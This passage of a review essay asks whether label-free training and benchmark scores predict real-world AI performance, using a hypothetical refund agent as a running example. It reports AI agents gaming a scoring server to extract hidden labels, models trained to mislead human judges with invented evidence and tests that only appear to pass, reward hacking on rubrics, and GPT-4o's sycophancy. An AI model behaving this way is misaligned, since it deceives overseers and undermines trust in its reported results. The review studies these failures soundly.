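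Imbalanced training data also hurt performance, though not consistently. The researchers trained each method on sequences of computer commands, then tested whether it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Each score is the chance that the method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. With balanced examples, CCS scored 0.75 on the smaller model.

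Real attacks might be even harder to detect. In this dataset, 58% of the safe sequences included a step written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did, so a method could have told some of them apart without recognising malice. On the other hand, two kinds of probe surprised the researchers by doing at least as well when trained only on incorrect GSM8K solutions as when trained on a balanced set. They did much worse when trained only on correct ones.

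For questions with no answer, the team mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to opinions. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

where the mathematics and the opinions count equally. The result is 50% if a method scores both in the same way. If the averages are equal but the mathematics scores are spread twice as widely, it is 80%. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method came in below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A refund model with this fault would sound almost as sure about day 34 as about a duplicate payment.

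Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained a probe on the unlabelled hard examples and the labelled easy ones together, hoping the easy task would rule out misleading patterns. In the second, they combined many probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth. Combined probes were the exception on the political statements. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable.

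These results don't show that the Claude assistant has the same faults. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning, which ICM relies on, and they had the models answer without writing out any reasoning. They also concede that mixing word problems with politics is artificial. Still, their warning that a failure can go unnoticed until it does serious damage applies to any label-free method used where nobody has the right answers. The shop could easily check for one such failure by rewriting the same request in a polite and a rude tone and comparing the labels.

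### Writing, advice and medicine

One of the more direct tests outside mathematics comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*. They reward the shape of a model's reasoning and ignore its answer. A program splits the written reasoning into sentences and groups similar ones into kinds of step, such as planning or calculating. It then links two kinds of step whenever one directly follows the other. The reward is

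R = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where *C* measures how often the neighbours of a step are also linked to each other, and *L* is the average number of links between two kinds of step. If three kinds of step form a line, C is 0 and L is 4/3, so the reward is 0.43. If four kinds are all linked to one another, C and L are both 1 and so is the reward. The idea comes from studies in which well-connected reasoning tended to go with correct answers.

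The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,294 open-ended prompts and tested it on WildBench, a set of tasks from real users, with responses graded by an AI model. They compared SARL with training on preference labels and with EMPO, a method similar to majority voting that rewards an answer when many of the model's other answers mean the same thing.

| WildBench category | Before training | Preference labels | EMPO | SARL |
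|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| Planning | 36.2 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| Information and advice | 48.7 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 53.5 |
| Mathematics | 16.4 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 27.7 |
| Code | 14.7 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| Overall | 29.9 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

EMPO provides the clearest evidence here that gains in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. Training a model with EMPO on mathematics problems raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5 to 71.5, almost as high as training on true answers did. On open-ended tasks, EMPO made the same model slightly worse. A developer would have had no reason to expect this from the mathematics results alone.

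SARL suggests that the gains can survive outside mathematics and code, since it improved every category without any labels. Its largest gains were still in code and mathematics, at about 15 and 11 points, while advice improved by about 5. Its advantage over training with preference labels is also less impressive than the overall scores suggest. Training with those labels hardly changed the model, and it used a different algorithm (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model). A better use of the same labels might have closed some of the gap.

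Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to exploit the reward and that WildBench scores vary with the AI model used as the judge. They expect the method to help less on simple tasks that need only a few steps. Many refund requests are simple tasks like this.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing label-free with label-based training on open-ended work. It isn't a comparison in real-world use, because the real users whose tasks make up WildBench didn't receive the trained models' answers. The experiment therefore provides no precedent for step 4 of the refund trial.

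In medicine, several research teams train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader checks one by one. Many use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria and assigned points. This saves some human work because nobody has to rate each new answer, but it isn't label-free, because physicians have already decided what a good answer to each conversation must contain.

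The studies mostly test models within the benchmark. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains models on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations and tests them on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the benchmark's hard subset for testing, but uses only one training run per configuration, so luck could account for some of the differences. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses only criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies. This makes the reward more reliable but excludes the questions on which doctors differ, where a method that needs fewer experts would be most useful.

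Rubrics are open to reward hacking too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem in medical and science models. It reports the same but weaker patterns on HealthBench, and attributes the smaller effect to a better balance of criteria. Even so, about 76% of HealthBench's criteria reward a response for including something, and only 22.5% for leaving something out. A rubric that mostly rewards inclusion gives a model an incentive to mention everything it can.

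### A method that worked in the laboratory and not on Claude

Another way to reduce human labelling is to let a weaker model supply the labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and study it partly because it resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak "teacher" labels examples, a stronger "student" trains on them, and the researchers see how far the student gets beyond its teacher. They report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

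PGR = (student − teacher) / (fully supervised student − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better methods. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The teacher and student were small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own ideas for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97, which means the student came close to the level it would have reached with true labels.

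Human judgements still guided the search. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. The researchers acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search. On a task with no labelled examples, the agents would have had no score to improve.

Unlimited attempts also encouraged cheating. Some agents took the examples they were least sure about, changed one prediction at a time, and learned the true label from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had written them and looked for groups with more correct ones.

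The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts, and new ones appeared after they blocked the earlier ones. They disqualified the entries they caught using them. Some shortcuts also worked on the harder mathematics and coding problems they had set aside to test generalisation. Doing well on harder examples from a similar source is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the right thing.

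The team then took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and tried them on mathematics and code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. It reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. So even before anyone tried a commercial model, a method that worked on one checkable subject could fail on another.

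The commercial test used a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. It first asks the strong model, in several wordings, which response it prefers. It then estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the two opinions. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and chooses response A, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A really is better is

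0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

so the method leans towards B and corrects the teacher. It trains the student on such corrected labels and then repeats the process with the improved student.

The method's best result on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and helpfulness data, was a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the model's preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct many labels. In the arithmetic above, if the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the combined figure is 70%, the same as the teacher's estimate.

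The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, and they don't think the result shows a basic limit. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and letting it reason first might produce clearer preferences. This is plausible but untested. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. Neither document reports testing the 0.97 method on a commercial model, so the Sonnet result is one failure of a good method and doesn't show how the best one would perform.

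### A second attempt, on Claude Opus 4.8

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported better results from a related system in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The system's agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Instead of PGR, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that each method closed.

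The agents first worked on small open models and, for each behaviour, had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks together. The score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored 0. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods drew on the small model's own outputs. Some methods also used public datasets, so the work wasn't strictly label-free.

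For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. These results are evidence that training can generalise beyond its tests if the tests are varied enough.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 20% is an average across six people's proposals, and Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by much less. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison.

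They then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its usual safety training. In about 60 hours, the system tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the measured safety gap. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

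This result goes further than the Sonnet 4 test, where the gain could not be distinguished from noise, but the two results measure different things. The Opus scores came from Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the small-model experiments, the researchers kept Petri as a separate test and did not use it to select anything. The agents working on Opus, however, were trying to raise the Petri score itself, and the 65% comes from the attempt that raised it most, so a fresh audit might find a gap of more than seven points between the two versions of Opus.

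Cheating was less common this time. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score, and none of them became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that open-ended research will bring more trouble, because training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. People may also struggle to follow the work. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of dense technical changes, and say that people who read the logs often got the wrong impression.

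Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and a method may have damaged abilities that they didn't measure. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. They describe all their evaluations, including Petri, as only proxies for how a model misbehaves in actual use.

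## Do benchmark scores predict results with real users and real work?

Researchers who compare benchmark scores with results in use have mostly studied ordinary commercial models, which learned partly from human labels. Their findings are about benchmark scores in general, but they matter for label-free training because almost all the evidence about it consists of such scores. If the refund shop reads that a model scored 95% on a test, it needs to know whether to expect 95% or 35% once customers start writing in.

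### Trials with patients and laboratory novices

The drop can be that large in medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks discussed earlier. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used other methods, usually a search engine.

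The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models in the trial: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time, while people using them did so less than 35% of the time and people using search tools did so over 40% of the time. A test of medical knowledge would have recorded only the 95% and missed the drop when people used the models. The models were worse at choosing the right next step, which they did just over 56% of the time alone, while people using them did so about 44% of the time.

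Much of the difficulty came from how people and chatbots communicated. People gave information a little at a time, left out important details, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also changed the answers. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. One reported "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, and got the correct advice to seek help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine.

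The volunteers were acting out a script, and someone who really had that headache might describe it differently. The models also date from late 2024. But the gap may remain even when users have medical training. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

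In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. At the time, such models were beating experts on biology benchmarks. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

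With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Other measures favoured AI: 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge gain but only weak evidence against a modest one. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

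An unsupervised refund agent avoids some of these problems because no clerk has to understand its advice. But it still depends on customers to describe what went wrong, and a customer who writes only "it came broken" may leave out as much as the second volunteer did.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a closer comparison, because the people who would have to use a piece of work can judge the same work that a benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code to fix each problem, and a program runs tests to check whether the change works. In ordinary practice, the project's maintainers also read a proposed change, called a pull request, before they merge it.

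For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, and METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

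Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of acceptable work, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could revise after feedback.

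Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same number of passing changes in the sample (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A model trained without labels could likewise match one trained with labels on a benchmark and still differ from it in something the benchmark doesn't measure.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 scored higher on coding benchmarks than an older model, but developers did not merge a larger share of its changes. The researchers suspect that the older model could already do most of what developers asked of it, and that the benchmarks represent real work poorly. Terminal-Bench's tasks, for instance, were chosen to be hard. The researchers acknowledge that the share of changes merged is an imperfect measure of productivity, and that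 they underestimate the difference between the models if it appears mainly when someone else reviews the work.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Writing code is only one step towards a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Among developers using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

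Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do. Suppose writing code takes half the time needed for a release, and reviewing and testing take the other half. A tool that makes the writing ten times as fast cuts the total to 55% of the original time, so releases come only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant writing would only double the pace. Coding benchmarks mostly test the writing, so a large and real improvement in scores can have only a small effect on the final product. The study wasn't a randomised trial, though, and it measured software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

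One company came closer to keeping its early gains. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Ten months later, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. After accounting for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. They call their results an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect, because this firm favoured AI and put no limit on spending.

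The researchers also tested whether new models had contributed. The apparent effects of three Claude releases were no larger than that of a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. So the data can't show whether higher-scoring models produced more work.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that a steady merge rate means little once review becomes lenient or automatic. The same problem affects any study that treats merging as proof of good work.

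### When the tests are wrong

Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the model has to make a program read Python's type hints. The hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

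That amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If passing those 82 required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Yet *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. Newer models may be better at guessing what the tests require. They may also have seen the answers, since the problems come from public code. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems. On one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description left out.

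OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected good solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so correcting the errors could raise or lower a model's score. Who runs the test also matters. *Vibe Coding* puts the best result in independent runs by the company Scale at roughly 60%, compared with 80.0% for the best score that a developer reported for its own model.

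A small scoring fault can mislead just as badly. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 676 tasks that agents carry out on Apple computers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which tested an agent on them, reports that the official scorer gave zero for all 12 tasks involving the clock. Those tasks belong to a category of 44, so the highest possible score was 32 out of 44, or 72.7%. The agent got exactly that score. Anyone who saw only the percentage would think the agent had failed about a quarter of the tasks, when it had passed all 32 that the scorer could mark as passed.

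### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Even a correct score can hide how unreliable an agent is. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines, separates two ways of counting repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates are

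pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose the refund agent handles a request correctly in six of eight runs. Its success rate on a single attempt is 75%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because there are only two failures and any four runs must include a success. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

Which number matters depends on the work. A mathematician looking for a proof may need only one success, since she can check the attempts and discard the bad ones. A shop that pays refunds without checking them needs the agent to be right every time, even when customers describe the same problem in different words.

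The best configuration that Fu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 in a framework called OpenClaw, solved 73.7% of tasks on a single attempt. They also ran tasks four times, and found that agents able to solve a similar share at least once could differ substantially in how consistently they did so. One agent that scores 73.7% might always solve the same tasks and always fail the rest, so it would still solve 73.7% of them four times running. Another with the same score might have a 73.7% chance on every task, and would solve only about 30% of them four times running. A shop could send the kinds of request the first agent fails on to a clerk, but with the second it wouldn't know which requests to send.

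Real agents usually fall between these extremes. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An agent using GPT-4o solved 22% of its hardest set of tasks on a single attempt, but only 9% on all three attempts. GPT-4o is now old, but the calculation is just as useful for newer models.

### Tasks without users or surroundings

Benchmark designers remove much of what surrounds a task at work to make it easy to repeat and score. When the Oxford researchers gave a chatbot the whole scenario at once, without a patient, it scored higher than when a person was involved. Designers may also leave out the other software that an agent would use. Fu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of their Mac tasks with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and 73.7% in OpenClaw, which also gave it direct commands and a library of ready-made skills.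 Where the library had no skill for a task, most models did worse in OpenClaw than without it. A shop whose refund system resembles neither setup can't tell which score applies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that developers often test models with different instructions, tools and computing power from those in the products they sell.

Self-contained tasks also leave out old code. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022. The estimate for older collections was 12%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Like old code, the refund shop's rules may have built up over a decade, with exceptions that nobody has written down.

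### Where scores did track results

Benchmark scores and field results have often moved in the same direction. In METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more passing changes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers also accepted many more of its changes. METR says that benchmarks are informative and can be used to compare models. It found some evidence that acceptance rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only models that had been the best at their release. The eye-screening system described earlier also did well in both the laboratory and clinics, although it missed more cases in clinics.

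Demirer and colleagues found that the gains in coding activity grew with each generation of tools and that their timing followed major model launches. However, Claude Fable 5's higher scores brought no more merged work. Both results can be true if better models help much more when they make a new kind of work possible than when the previous model could already do the job. The refund shop may gain a lot from the first model that can read a photograph of a torn seam, but little from the next one that does better on Olympiad problems.

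### Benchmarks built from professional work

Newer benchmarks are meant to narrow the gap by using tasks based on people's jobs. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests models on long professional tasks such as appeal letters and credit memos. It describes OpenAI's GDPval as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's document or spreadsheet with a professional's, without knowing which is which. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 new tasks that would take an expert a median of 4.0 hours and typically come with six source files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval's public tasks.

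Models do much less well when the work has to be right in every respect. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) contains 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a complete spreadsheet or data file and a list of criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 38.3%, and the median across 20 model configurations was 19.3%. Each request has about 11 criteria, so a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of attempts. Requiring every criterion to be met may be right for a tax calculation and too severe for a first draft that a colleague will correct.

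Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because their scoring rules differ. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), another test of professional tasks, gave GPT-5 a mean score of 67.0%, the highest at the time, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 is better at office work than Gemini 4 Argon. Tests of the same occupation can also disagree. *ORQA* (2026) compared its test of professional knowledge with GDPval in nine occupations and found that the two agreed only in general direction. Models averaged 82.8% on its questions for nurse practitioners but beat human professionals in fewer than a quarter of GDPval's comparisons for that job. For lawyers, they scored 42.2% on the questions but won at least half of the comparisons. The disagreement is partly a matter of construct validity, since recalling the right legal provision and writing a good legal document are different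 abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same concept often ranked models differently, especially when the concept was a kind of safety.

Realistic tasks also cover only part of a job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a GDPval task as a stand-in for one part of an occupation, and only five examples per occupation are public. A lawyer's work includes finding out what the client wants, but in a benchmark, somebody has done this before the request is written. More realistic tasks are also harder to grade. GDPval relies on experts' preferences, while GDP.xlsx uses an AI judge that can open the spreadsheet and apply the criteria, so a model's score there depends partly on how accurately the judge grades.

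## How can results be judged where there is no answer key?

Somebody has to check that the AI judge for GDP.xlsx grades accurately. The clerks on the refund shop's panel also make mistakes, and checking them is similarly difficult because nobody has a list of correct decisions.

A trial still needs a reference standard, which in open-ended work is usually a person's judgement or another model's. Neither suits label-free training well, because the method is meant to end reliance on people's judgement, and a model judge may share the trained model's mistakes. The Claude reward model that graded the ICM assistant may have done so.

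### Approval from users

The easiest standard to apply is whether users like the result. OpenAI relied on this standard in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

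OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally gave good results. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

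Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease. It sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only an expert's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In its earlier statement, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

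The A/B test compared models on real users, much like step 4 of the refund trial, and the worse model scored higher. A larger sample would probably have given the same result, because the update had pushed the model towards winning users' approval, which is what the test measured. Similarly, a refund agent trained on customers' ratings would learn to pay everyone, and it would look successful in a trial that counted satisfied customers.

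The case isn't evidence against label-free training, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people. Users can still be useful judges. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped expose the problem within two days of the full release.

### Answers that the supervisors lack

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed how people can come to approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained small models to earn human approval, or a stand-in for it, and then asked people whether the models' answers were right.

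In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, while the people who had established the correct answers had no time limit. Training on general chat preferences raised the model's approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. Training on ratings of arguments about such passages raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 41% to 65%. In programming, where judges had ten minutes, that share rose by 18 points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to run.

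In a "sandwiching" test, the model is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than experts who know the answers. The supervisors try to get good work out of the model, and the experts' answers show whether they succeeded. The 2024 experiment came close to this, although its judges lacked time more than expertise.

The shop could run its own version with old requests that an investigation later settled, for example by tracing the parcel. New clerks would see only the customer's message and the agent's recommendation, and the shop would count how many wrong recommendations they approved. Like the test on blog posts described earlier, this works only for cases where somebody knows the answer.

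The 2024 models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The GPT-4o update later revealed a related weakness in a widely used product. Developers also now use AI judges for much of the marking. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that human marking is too slow and expensive for continuous use during training, and that developers now use AI verdicts as training rewards too. A model trained this way may learn to convince an AI judge instead of a person.

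### How far experts agree

Most people would trust a panel of experts with enough time and written criteria, but experts often disagree. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 consultations from HealthBench, the health benchmark described earlier, for use in Japan. Two physicians independently decided whether a model's response met each criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

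κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so κ was 0.51, roughly halfway between luck and perfect agreement.

Experts agree less when a question calls for more judgement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians make 1,296 judgements about a model's responses to real laboratory reports. They scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The physicians scored 0.96 when judging whether the model's calculations met the criteria, but only 0.80 when judging whether it had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient.

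These scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains. If 90% of criteria are unmet, a grader that always answers "unmet" agrees with the physicians 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

Agreement was also weak on business advice. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Two experts ranked the answers to each question. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed on which of two answers was better about 67% of the time. Rankings based on a checklist agreed slightly better, with a τ of 0.43, or about 72% of pairs.

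Averaging many verdicts removes much of this noise. The ten harshest and ten most lenient evaluators ranked the models in nearly the same order, and 150 questions were enough to establish that order. A panel can therefore compare two models well over hundreds of cases but still be unreliable on any single case. This makes it better suited to step 4 of the refund trial than to a customer's appeal.

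Checklists can also favour the people who write them. In the same project, experts' own answers passed 92.4% of a sample of 33 tasks, while the best model passed 56.9% of all tasks. But the same experts had also written the questions and checklists, and had revised them until another model met no more than 60% of the checklist on average. Arnal and colleagues, who work for the company Sovrano AI, have good evidence that the models fall short of these experts' standards, but the size of the gap depends partly on how they built the test.

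Written criteria can also be wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. In one case, the criteria awarded 7 points for stopping a medicine and also deducted 10 for stopping it. Other criteria made sense in one country but not another. A translated case about chest pain required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54 responses earned the points for telling the patient to call an ambulance. After the criterion was changed to require Japan's number, 48 did. Yet localising the whole benchmark raised the average score across 18 models by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the fault.

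### Whether AI judges can stand in for experts

All nine AI graders that Hisada and colleagues tested matched the physicians' final verdicts better than the two physicians matched each other. The graders scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a balanced measure, and the physicians scored 0.76. This comparison is unfair to the physicians. The researchers compared the graders with verdicts reached after resolving disagreements, but compared each physician with another physician, who could also be wrong. If two physicians each match the final verdict 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time. Each physician could therefore be as good as the best AI grader.

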